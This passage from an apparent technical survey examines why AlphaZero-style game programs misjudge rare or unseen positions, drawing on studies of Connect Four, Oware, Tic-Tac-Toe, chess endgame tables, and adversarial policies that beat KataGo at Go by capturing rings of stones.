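Neumann and Gros compare this with a theory of language models in which a network learns separate skills in order of frequency. The theory predicts that error will jump from low to high at some rank. In Connect Four the error rises gradually, probably because positions aren't separate skills and what a network learns from one helps it with others.

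Rare positions in Connect Four also tend to come late in the game, so the curve doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors. Late boards are crowded, and moving one disc can turn a win into a loss. That may be hard for a network that judges the board in a single pass, even when the solver has few continuations left to check. Comparing common and rare positions with the same number of discs would help separate the two explanations.

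More recent evidence on move choice supports the same conclusion. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports that standard AlphaZero programs chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time in their own Connect Four games, but only 59% of the time (33 of 56) in positions reached through random moves. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 46% to 71%, which is below 78.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the random positions may also be harder for reasons other than rarity.

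### Frequent endings in Oware and Checkers

In Connect Four and Pentago, every move adds a piece, so the number of possible boards is still large when the game ends. The most common positions are openings. In Checkers and Oware, a game in which players move seeds around twelve pits, captures gradually empty the board and many games pass through the same endings. One king against another in Checkers allows only 992 placements. Three seeds can lie in the twelve pits of Oware in 364 ways. (Neumann and Gros give 1,728, which treats the seeds as distinguishable.)

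The first hundred positions in the Oware ranking are all openings. From rank 164 onwards, more than 80% of the positions are late ones, and they cause a visible bump in the frequency curve. The change is more gradual in Checkers, where the bump appears only at very high ranks.

In both games, playing strength rises with network size up to a point and then falls. Oware networks with different training settings achieved higher ratings, so the programs had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros suspect that the late positions take up capacity that large networks need for openings.

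Neumann and Gros's evidence comes mainly from Oware. For all but the largest networks, the value error jumps by up to a factor of ten at the rank where late positions start to outnumber early ones. The largest networks show no such jump. When Neumann and Gros separate the two phases, larger networks have lower errors on late positions but higher errors on early ones. During the training of the largest network, its error on openings fell and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling.

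According to Neumann and Gros's presentation slides, the larger Oware networks have lower error overall. A test that averaged the error over frequent positions from these records could therefore rank the largest network first even though it is a weaker player. Accuracy in the endings adds little to playing strength because so few moves remain that even a badly guided search can find the best one. In the opening, the search can't reach the end of the game and relies on the network's estimates. An Oware test should therefore report errors for the opening and the endings separately.

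It is less clear why the large networks get worse at openings. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the value of an opening changes during training as the programs improve, while the value of a nearly finished game stays the same. A large network might then retain what it learned about endings but fail to relearn the openings. However, removing all late turns from the training data did not solve the problem.

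The Oware errors are also measured against the results of training games, not against a solver. An opening's recorded result depends on every move that follows, so part of the higher error could come from less predictable games. The drop in playing strength doesn't depend on this reference, so it shows that the large networks do have a problem.

### Two averages from the same errors

The choice of weights matters a lot in a record that follows Zipf's law. Suppose such a record has 100,000 distinct positions and an exponent of 1. The position at rank n then has a (1/n) / 12.09 share of all occurrences, where 12.09 is the sum of 1/n over all 100,000 ranks. The sum over the first 100 ranks is 5.19, so the 100 most frequent positions supply about 43% of occurrences. The 1,000 most frequent supply about 62%.

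Suppose also that a program makes no mistakes in the 1,000 most frequent positions and chooses a bad move in 20% of the others. Weighted by occurrence, its error rate is

0.381 × 20% = 7.6%

With each distinct position counted once, it is

(99,000 / 100,000) × 20% = 19.8%

The 7.6% is how often the program will go wrong in games like the recorded ones, which matters to someone who will use it with the same opponents and settings. The 19.8% is the chance of a mistake in a position picked at random from the list of distinct positions. It matters more if people will use the program to analyse unusual lines or if an opponent will try to avoid common ones. Neither figure covers legal positions that never occurred in the record. A tester can check all of those only in small solved games.

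Even the lower error rate, 7.6%, means about three bad moves in a 40-move game, all of them outside the 1,000 common positions. Almost every game reaches some rare positions, even though each one hardly ever occurs.

The gap between the two averages depends on the exponent and on the size of the record.

| Exponent | Distinct positions | Share of the top 100 | Share of the top 1,000 | Error by occurrence | Error with each position counted once |
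|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100,000 | 43% | 62% | 7.6% | 19.8% |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 18% | 34% | 13.2% | 19.8% |
| 1.0 | 10 million | 31% | 45% | 11.0% | 20.0% |

Changing the exponent from 1.0 to 0.8, roughly the range that Neumann and Gros found, nearly doubles the occurrence-weighted error even though the program makes the same mistakes. This makes it hard to compare occurrence-weighted scores from two games, or from two records of different sizes.

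If a tester removes duplicates after drawing a sample, the resulting error rate is neither the rate in play nor the rate over the whole list, and it changes with the size of the sample. For example, if a tester draws 1,000 occurrences at random from the first record in the table, about 83 of them will be the same position. Removing duplicates leaves around 620 positions, with an expected error of about 12%. To count each position once, the tester has to remove duplicates from the entire record before drawing the sample.

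A separate score for rare cases avoids some of this trouble. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, tested programs in simulated rooms and mazes where some objects and tasks appeared far more often than others. One program trained on 50 objects seemed nearly perfect when they appeared as often as in training, but it succeeded less than 60% of the time with the ten rarest. Chan and colleagues therefore score every program twice, once with all training situations equally likely and once with only the rarest 20%. The designers set the frequencies in these experiments, while in self-play the program's own moves largely determine them. The same two scores would still work for a game record.

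### Training by frequency or with equal weights

Frequency also matters when developers choose positions for training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained chess networks on positions from human games on Lichess, labelled with Stockfish's evaluations. They removed duplicate positions from the training data. They tested the effect of this on a network with about 9 million parameters by comparing two ways of drawing positions from the same set, which came from a million games. One method gave every distinct position the same chance, while the other drew each position in proportion to how often it had occurred before they removed the duplicates.

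| Sampling in training | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Each distinct position equally likely | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| In proportion to frequency | 49.9% | 48.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues think that sampling each distinct position equally worked better because the network saw more varied positions. Sampling by frequency fills much of the training data with the starting position and popular openings, which a network can learn from far fewer examples.

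The figures for the best move favour equal sampling, because the test set also counts each distinct position once. If the test had weighted positions by how often they occur, openings would have counted for much more, and the gap might have been smaller or even reversed. The puzzles are a better guide, because only about 1.4% of their starting positions appear in the training data and the network must find the whole sequence of moves to solve one. The difference of 33 percentage points on 1,000 puzzles is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of puzzles. But puzzles mostly have one clearly correct line, so the result is weak evidence about quiet play.

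This evidence also doesn't show that AlphaZero would improve with equal sampling. The networks studied learned from fixed answers and human games, whereas a self-play program's results change as it learns. A position that occurs often in its games also provides many separate results to average.

### Positions that occur only once

Neumann and Gros exclude positions that appeared only once from their main analysis of errors. This was hard to avoid, because one occurrence isn't enough to tell whether a position turns up once in a million games or once in a billion. But most of the distinct positions in their data appeared only once, so their error curves cover only the more frequent minority.

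Leaving out positions that occur only once also changes the mix of positions in a test. For Oware and Checkers, Neumann and Gros compared the difference in captures between the two players with and without the least frequent positions, most of which occurred only once. The two distributions differed markedly. A test restricted to repeated positions may therefore contain the wrong proportion of one-sided games.

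In chess, a larger archive still gains new positions at nearly the same rate per game. Ruoss and colleagues counted 591,897 distinct positions in 10,000 human games and about 530 million in 10 million games, an average of 59 and 53 per game respectively.

The programs were also much smaller than AlphaZero, using simple networks with three hidden layers. Neumann and Gros identified each position by the board, without the move history. Given the human chess and Go data, the frequency pattern probably carries over to larger games. There is much less reason to assume that errors rise with rank in the same way, because nobody has a solver that could check for errors in full chess or Go.

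If the record stores the search probabilities, a tester can still roughly estimate how likely a position was to occur, even if it appears only once, by applying the product formula from the first section to the moves that led there. The estimate leaves out other move orders that reach the same board, and it applies only to the network and temperature that produced the game. But it would let the tester sort these positions into groups, from fairly likely to extremely unlikely, and report the error for each group.

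## Solved games, where every position can be checked

Neumann and Gros's error curves end with the rarest positions that occurred in training, because positions that never occurred have no frequency rank. In full chess or Go, nobody knows the correct values of most of these unseen positions. But in a small game that researchers have solved, a computer can give the exact result of every legal position under perfect play. A tester can then list the positions, count how often each came up in self-play, and check the program on the ones that never did.

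### Every legal position in Tic-Tac-Toe

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained an open-source version of AlphaZero on 500,000 games of Tic-Tac-Toe, with 25 simulations per move. They had it play 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent, going first in some and second in others. It quickly learned to draw, the best possible result against perfect play. They then compared the network's value for every legal position with the true value.

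The second test went much worse. They found one cluster of positions with a value error above 1 and another with an error above 3.5. The error can't exceed 1 in a drawn position, where the true value is 0, so an error above 1 means that the network favours the wrong side in a won or lost position. An error above 3.5 means that it is nearly certain of the wrong winner.

The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. Grupen and colleagues measure how badly the network judges such positions, which they call generalization error, and report an average of 1.44. A network that rated every position as a draw would average at most 1, since its error would be 1 on each won or lost position and 0 on each draw. The trained network is therefore confidently wrong about many unfamiliar positions.

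Some positions stayed unfamiliar, which is surprising in so small a game. Tic-Tac-Toe has 5,478 legal positions, including finished games, and each game lasts five to nine moves. The 500,000 training games therefore contain at least 2.5 million positions, counting repeats, or an average of more than 450 for every legal position. But they are spread unevenly, because self-play settles on a few good lines and repeats them. Even a test that counted each recorded position once would leave out any position that never occurred.

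Rare positions might also be harder to judge, which was the difficulty with the Connect Four curve in the previous section. To control for this, Grupen and colleagues trained another AlphaZero whose games began from random legal positions, so that it saw all of them many times. It made essentially no errors above 3. AlphaZero could therefore learn the rare positions, and the ordinary version made errors because it had not practised them. The researchers point out that random starting positions don't scale to more complex games.

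### A policy and a value that disagree

In some positions the network's policy chose the winning move while its value predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training rule allows this because it corrects the policy and the value separately.

To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the values into a second set of move probabilities. For each legal move a, they take the network's value v(a) for the position it leads to, as seen by the player making the move, and compute

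πᵥ(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then calculate how far the search probabilities π are from πᵥ:

misalignment = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / πᵥ(a) )

The misalignment is 0 when the two sets are identical, but it can be well above 0 even when policy and value agree completely. Suppose that one of five legal moves wins, the other four lose, and the network values all five correctly. Because values only run from −1 to 1, πᵥ gives the winning move just 65%. If the search gives it 100%, the misalignment is log(1/0.65), or 0.43, although both favor the same move. This may explain why the version trained from random positions had almost perfect values but higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero. The value errors are more reliable evidence than the misalignment.

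Grupen and colleagues propose a remedy, VISA-VIS, that makes two changes to training. First, during self-play, the program randomly chooses some moves by the usual search probabilities and others by πᵥ, so a poor output of either kind affects the games. Second, it adds positions to the training data. For each position in a game, the program generates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions, whose true values follow from the original. It finds the version whose value differs most from the network's value for the original, and stores both. Fluri and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero.

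With both changes, the generalization error fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Only 0.6% of positions still had errors above 3, about a seventh of the share for ordinary AlphaZero. Both changes also widen the range of positions in training. Under πᵥ, the best move is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the worst, so those moves are fairly random. The transformed boards add positions that the games may have missed. Grupen (2023), whose dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* includes this work, attributes the method's success partly to better exploration. The gain may therefore come more from added practice than from agreement between the two outputs.

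### Games made of the least likely moves

Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion possible positions, too many to check one by one. Grupen and colleagues searched for positions that AlphaZero misjudges in Connect Four and 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe by making it play against itself and always choose the move with the lowest search probability. In the example from the first section, where a search gives three moves 60, 30 and 10 visits, this rule plays the third. The game soon leaves the lines that AlphaZero practised in training, which lasted 1.75 million games for 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 7.5 million for Connect Four.

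They played 100,000 such games for each and collected the distinct endgame positions, where a computer can work out the true result. They kept only the positions where AlphaZero's value error was above 1.

| Game | Positions kept | Mean error, AlphaZero | Mean error, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

AlphaZero's mean errors don't represent its typical error because, under the selection rule, every error is between 1 and 4. A mean above 2 therefore shows only that many of the worst errors are severe. These results also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Grupen and colleagues don't report how many endgame positions they examined to find the ones they kept.

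The choice of positions also favours VISA-VIS. Almost any other program will look better than AlphaZero on a collection of AlphaZero's mistakes, including a second AlphaZero trained from a different random start. To measure VISA-VIS's actual gain, a tester would need to run that second AlphaZero on the same positions. This bias matters less for 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, where three separately trained AlphaZero models all made large errors on more than 10,000 positions, so the mistakes are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

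Positions found this way can be very odd. When a player has an immediate win, search usually gives the winning move most of the visits, so the rule makes the player choose another move. The opponent may then pass up a win too, and the game continues for several moves after it would ordinarily have ended. An opponent can't force such a position alone, because AlphaZero also has to play its least favoured moves to reach it. These positions therefore show gaps in what the network has learned, without establishing that those gaps would lose it a game.

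### Random and near-optimal positions in Connect Four

A tester can compare error rates between programs by using a fixed set of positions, chosen without looking at the programs' mistakes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) built two such sets for Connect Four. One has 1,500 positions from games of random moves. The other has 1,500 from games that a perfect solver played against itself with occasional random moves, so its positions are closer to those a strong player meets.

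Each set has six groups, based on the number of moves played and the number remaining. Positions with at most 14 moves played and at least 28 remaining are the hardest openings, while those with at least 28 played and fewer than 14 remaining are easy endgames. Random games tend to end quickly, so without balancing across these groups, the first set would contain mostly early positions.

Boige and colleagues use two measures. Their value error is the average absolute difference between the network's value and the true one, without the squaring used so far. A network that gives 0.8 to a lost position has an error of 1.8 on this measure rather than 3.24. Regret measures the move instead:

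regret = (true value of the position) − (true value after the chosen move)

with both values seen from the side of the player who moves. Turning a win into a draw costs 1, and turning it into a loss costs 2. If the position is already lost, every move has a regret of 0. The two measures can diverge, since a network that overrates every position by 0.3 has a value error of 0.3 but still ranks the moves correctly.

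The study compared AlphaZero, at settings from 32 to 512 simulations, with a simpler program that learns only values and uses no tree search. The simpler program's method, approximate value iteration (AVI), sets the training value of a position to the best value available one move later. During training, the program plays a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move it values most.

On the positions from random play, AVI had a lower value error than AlphaZero at every budget. AVI's random moves in training may have given it more practice on positions like these. Its regret was close to that of the strongest AlphaZero versions. In matches, AlphaZero with 512 simulations did slightly better than AVI despite its higher value error, with AVI averaging −0.09 ± 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

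It is less clear whether the ranking changes on the near-optimal positions. Boige and colleagues show those results as curves, without a table of final scores, and don't compare the two rankings. In their breakdown by phase and difficulty, they describe AVI's errors as lower than or competitive with AlphaZero's throughout. This suggests no large reversal, but programs with similar scores could still have swapped ranks.

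### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tables

Chess remains unsolved, but endgame tables give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endgames. They listed every legal position in nine endgames, such as queen against rook, counting mirror images once, and kept the about 20.7 million positions where the choice of move affects the result. Leela chose one move in each. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

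Haque (2021), in a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the test to a five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen, using 830,716 positions from a 1% random sample. The table shows how often Leela's strong network made a mistake.

| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
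| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With four pieces, 400 simulations reduced mistakes from 47,581 to 714. The endgame of king and pawn against king and pawn accounted for 423 of the 714. Error rates rise steeply with the number of pieces, but Haque chose the five-piece endgame partly because it is difficult, so the last column may overstate the trend.

Search doesn't fully make up for a poor network. A version from early in training made mistakes in 10.0% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.83% with 400 simulations, which is still more than three times the strong network's error rate without search.

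Haque also sorted the positions by how far ahead a player has to see. This distance is the number of plies to checkmate under best play for a won position, and the number of plies in the longest loss that a wrong move allows for a drawn one. The network alone made more mistakes at distances where few legal positions exist, even at short distances where the win should be easy. With 400 simulations, this pattern disappeared, and the remaining mistakes were all at long distances.

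This looks like the effect of practice that Grupen and colleagues found, with the network weak on rare kinds of position and search weak on deep ones. But the number of legal positions at a given distance is only a proxy for how often they appeared in Leela's training. Haque leaves counting positions in the self-play data to future work.

The error rates also give an absurd arrangement of four pieces the same weight as one that is common in tournaments. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) instead starts from recorded human games, picks out the positions with few enough pieces for the tables, and labels each move that worsens the result as an error. The same could be done with Leela's self-play games. If the error rate on positions from those games were far lower than the rate on the full list, the difference would show how much a test drawn from game records misses.

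The choice of endgames in a test can determine which program looks better. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs' networks without search. In won positions with a rook against a pawn, Stockfish's network erred 3.56% of the time and Leela's 1.17%. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish's network made fewer errors, at 0.26% to Leela's 1.14%.

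### Mistakes that search doesn't correct

In a few positions, search made Leela's choice worse. In one that Haque describes, with a queen and rook against a queen, the network's first choice was a winning rook move. After 36 simulations, the search switched to a king move that only draws, and it didn't settle on a winning move again until it had run more than 80,000. As the visits add up, the choice depends less on the move probabilities and more on the values of positions further down the tree. If many of those values are wrong, a longer search gives them more influence.

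In a more extreme case, a puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of them on a capture and 7.4% on the check that begins the mate. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives another example, in which Leela missed a winning sequence after searching more than a million positions. According to *Impartial Games*, conventional chess programs, which use alpha-beta search, would typically find such a mate almost at once, so the difficulty lay in how the network directed the search.

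KataGo has similar trouble in Go. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on endgame puzzles that divide into separate small fights, which an exact solver can add up. On 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, its strong network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. As they raised the search budget towards 102,400 visits, its success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move.

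Playing some of the problems to the end with the solver also produced 126 easier positions. KataGo got 98.3% of these right with 100 visits. When it had to play on against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of the games. A small error rate per move adds up over a game against an opponent that exploits every mistake. These are constructed puzzles in which half a point decides the result, so KataGo's error rate in ordinary endgames is probably much lower.

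### Whether errors on unreached positions matter

One view is that errors on positions a program never reaches do no harm. A program that plays perfectly from the start doesn't need to evaluate correctly the positions that only bad play could produce, and learning them would waste training. Boige and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that very broad training data may go mostly to irrelevant positions, though they add that narrow data may miss important ones. The best evidence for this view is the Tic-Tac-Toe program, which drew against a perfect opponent despite its bad values.

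Grupen and colleagues argue that search only masks the errors. They suspect, but don't test, that the same weaknesses explain why small changes to a Go position mislead AlphaZero-style programs and why opponents trained to exploit these programs can beat them.

Search could mask a network's error in Tic-Tac-Toe. When three squares are empty, at most 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 positions can follow, so 25 simulations can visit most or all of them. The search then uses the actual results of finished games instead of the network's estimates. Even earlier in the game, the network's value for the current board does not affect the choice of move, which depends on later positions.

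A position that never occurs in a game may still come up when the program searches from one that does. If the network badly underrates the position after a good move, the search may try the move once and drop it. The program then doesn't play the move, so it gets no results from it and never corrects the value. An overrated position is more likely to be corrected, because the program plays into it and learns from losing. Underrating can survive even in a program that plays perfectly, provided that another move is just as good.

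The solved games settle part of the argument by showing that less search exposes errors. In four-piece endgames, Leela's strong network made about 67 times as many mistakes without search as it did with 400 simulations, and some of the mistakes that search removed were in easy positions of uncommon kinds. The errors also matter to anyone who uses a program for analysis, because the user can enter a position that the program might not reach in its own games.

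Bad values also appear to worsen play when the program uses search. Boige and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's values with AVI's and left its policy and search unchanged. The program then more often got the result it should have against a perfect opponent, in both Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, at every search budget they tried. However, AVI's values may also be better on common positions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from rare or unseen ones.

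It is still unknown whether an opponent can exploit these errors when the program searches as deeply as it did in training. A perfect opponent can't fully test this, because it never makes a mistake and so never reaches the positions that follow one. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a tester could run a complete test by recording the program's move in each position and following every legal reply, including mistakes, to the end of the game. If the program never gave away a draw or a win, no opponent could exploit its errors in other positions. Repeating the test with 10 simulations, then 5, then 1 would show when the errors begin to affect results. Grupen and colleagues report no such test. Full-size Go has far too many replies to list, so a tester has to search for an opponent that finds the lines where the program loses.

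## KataGo and opponents who play into positions self-play seldom reaches

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to find lines of play in which KataGo loses. The attacker wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searches enough to be stronger than any person, but the attacker itself loses to beginners. Unlike a tester who adds stones to a recorded position, the attacker can only play legal moves or pass, so an opponent can bring about every position in which KataGo makes a mistake in these games.

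### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

The attacker has the same design as KataGo, a policy-value network with tree search. It plays against a copy of KataGo that no longer learns, rather than against itself. The attacker trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The attacker also needs a different search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, since both sides use it. The attacker predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's network and uses the usual search formula only for its own moves. It has to evaluate positions with KataGo's network, which anyone can download, but it doesn't need to inspect the weights. This prediction ignores KataGo's search. A more exact version repeats that search every time it predicts a reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of search steps KataGo runs per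 move.

An attacker that starts from a random network would lose every game to the finished KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early KataGo networks that used no search, then against later ones, and then against the final network as they raised its search budget in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. The attacker moved to the next opponent once it won more than half its games, or three-quarters in the later steps.

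The attacker's network has 6 blocks, compared with KataGo's 40. It trained on about a million games, using 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). KataGo trained on about 57 million games, using at least 15,881 GPU-days. The attacker trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo but used at most 14% as much computation, a larger share because games against a deeply searching KataGo take a lot of computation.

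### The first attack and the scoring rule

An earlier attacker, which took only 20 GPU-days to train, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. The attacker secured one corner and left some stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too.

When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, or unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games have no such step. The attacker's stones stayed on the board and kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them, so KataGo lost a game that human players would have considered a win for KataGo.

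Critics suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned to play as people do, or because of its settings. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its features for human-style play. KataGo had also trained under these rules and receives them as an input. Its predictions support their reply, because they show that it misjudged the score under those rules. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Still, a little search removed the weakness. The attacker won 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits and none when it had 32 or more.

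Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones. This second attack also wins under human scoring, which makes the dispute over the first attack irrelevant, and it works equally well against KataGo without the patch.

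The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, neither side should play in a corner because whoever plays there first loses stones. The patched program wasn't allowed to pass, so it had to play there. Another attacker regularly set up such corners and beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the ordinary one.

### A ring of stones

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A cyclic group forms a closed ring around opposing stones.

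The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then builds a second wall outside the ring and gradually fills the ring's liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo predicted a better than 90% chance of winning before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started to close in at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

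David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of 3 from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. A ring with 3 liberties might seem to have 6 after two laps and 9 after three, so a group close to capture would look safe.

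To test whether the loop matters, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break it without changing the best move or the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. In one late layer, the difference was concentrated in two or three of the network's 256 channels (the grids of numbers that each layer computes). Those channels stayed the same when the researchers made a similar edit to an already broken loop. These comparisons link the error to the loop, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice.

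### Win rates and search

The table gives the ring attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best human players at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. With only 50 games played at ten million visits, the 95% confidence interval for the opponent's win rate runs from about 58% to 84%, but even at the lower end KataGo loses more often than it wins.

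More search does help in individual positions. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

The finished attacker sets deeper traps than the earlier version. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's games. The expert also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

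### Beginners, experts and other programs

Wang and colleagues put the attacker on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

The team's expert learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat it when it started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

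The trained attacker did less well against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are remarkable for a novice-level player, but they understate how vulnerable the programs are, because the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies. A person can adjust to the opponent, so the human wins are better evidence that many programs share the weakness.

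### Whether rings are rare in self-play

Wang and colleagues describe cyclic groups as very uncommon in normal play. The network may therefore misjudge them because it saw few in training, as Grupen and colleagues found with rare positions in Tic-Tac-Toe. But none of these studies reports how often cyclic groups occur in KataGo's self-play records. In the same discussion, also titled *Go has been un-solved*, Wu says such positions come up only every few years in professional games, but self-play may produce them at a different rate.

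KataGo's training games are public, so a tester could write a program to find rings, which are groups that enclose opposing stones, and count how many were attacked and how many were captured. Even if rings appeared in only one game in 100,000, the 57 million games would contain about 570 examples.

Counting attacks separately from rings matters because the same network plays both sides in self-play. If KataGo's network rates a ring as safe, neither side has much reason to surround it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm that it was safe. Rings could therefore be fairly common while captured rings are almost absent, partly because the network overestimates their safety.

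KataGo's own training provides the strongest evidence that practice matters. From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search. However, Wu had spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. These probably taught the network more than an equal number of ordinary cyclic groups would have, so the improvement doesn't prove that low frequency caused the original failure.

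The type of network is another possible cause. All the programs mentioned so far use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu was more than 70% confident that the weakness came from this design together with a lack of examples.

### Three defences

Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker against the May 2023 network for another 1,155 GPU-days. The attacker then won 188 of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of the same training, or a different defence, would hold up better.

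Tseng and colleagues first attacked later KataGo networks. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much training on attack positions as the May 2023 network. A new ring attacker won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a longer and larger ring and beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

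They also found an attack that doesn't need a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search.

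For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the unprotected KataGo of 2022 against the original attacker, then retrained the attacker against the result, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker when using 256 visits. But the last attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as the final version of KataGo, won 42% of games against it even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

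A separate attacker, which had never played the versions from the earlier rounds, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits. Its training took less than 5% as much computation as the final version's. At 4,096 visits the attacker won only 4% of games, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board, and trained it from scratch through self-play. If the convolutional design had caused the errors in judging rings, this program should have avoided them. But a retrained attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

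| Defence | Original attacker | New ring attacker, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fails | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

The last column does not rank the defences fairly, because the same number of visits gives them different playing strengths. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits by the researchers' estimate, and 65,536 is about a thousand times that number. The transformer reaches the level of top human players only at about 32,768. The original attacker's 2.5% win rate against the transformer doesn't show that the transformer is protected, because that attacker trained against KataGo and does about as badly against ELF OpenGo.

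Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause and that self-play is a likely one. A program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits may never explore the moves that would expose its mistakes. But the transformer also learned without examples from attack games, so its failure could equally be due to self-play itself or to a lack of examples, which was Wu's other suggestion.

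In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a public summary of the study, KataGo's developer cautions against reading much into which variant each attacker finds, since most attackers still capture rings. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had encountered, but they did not reliably handle rings of other shapes.

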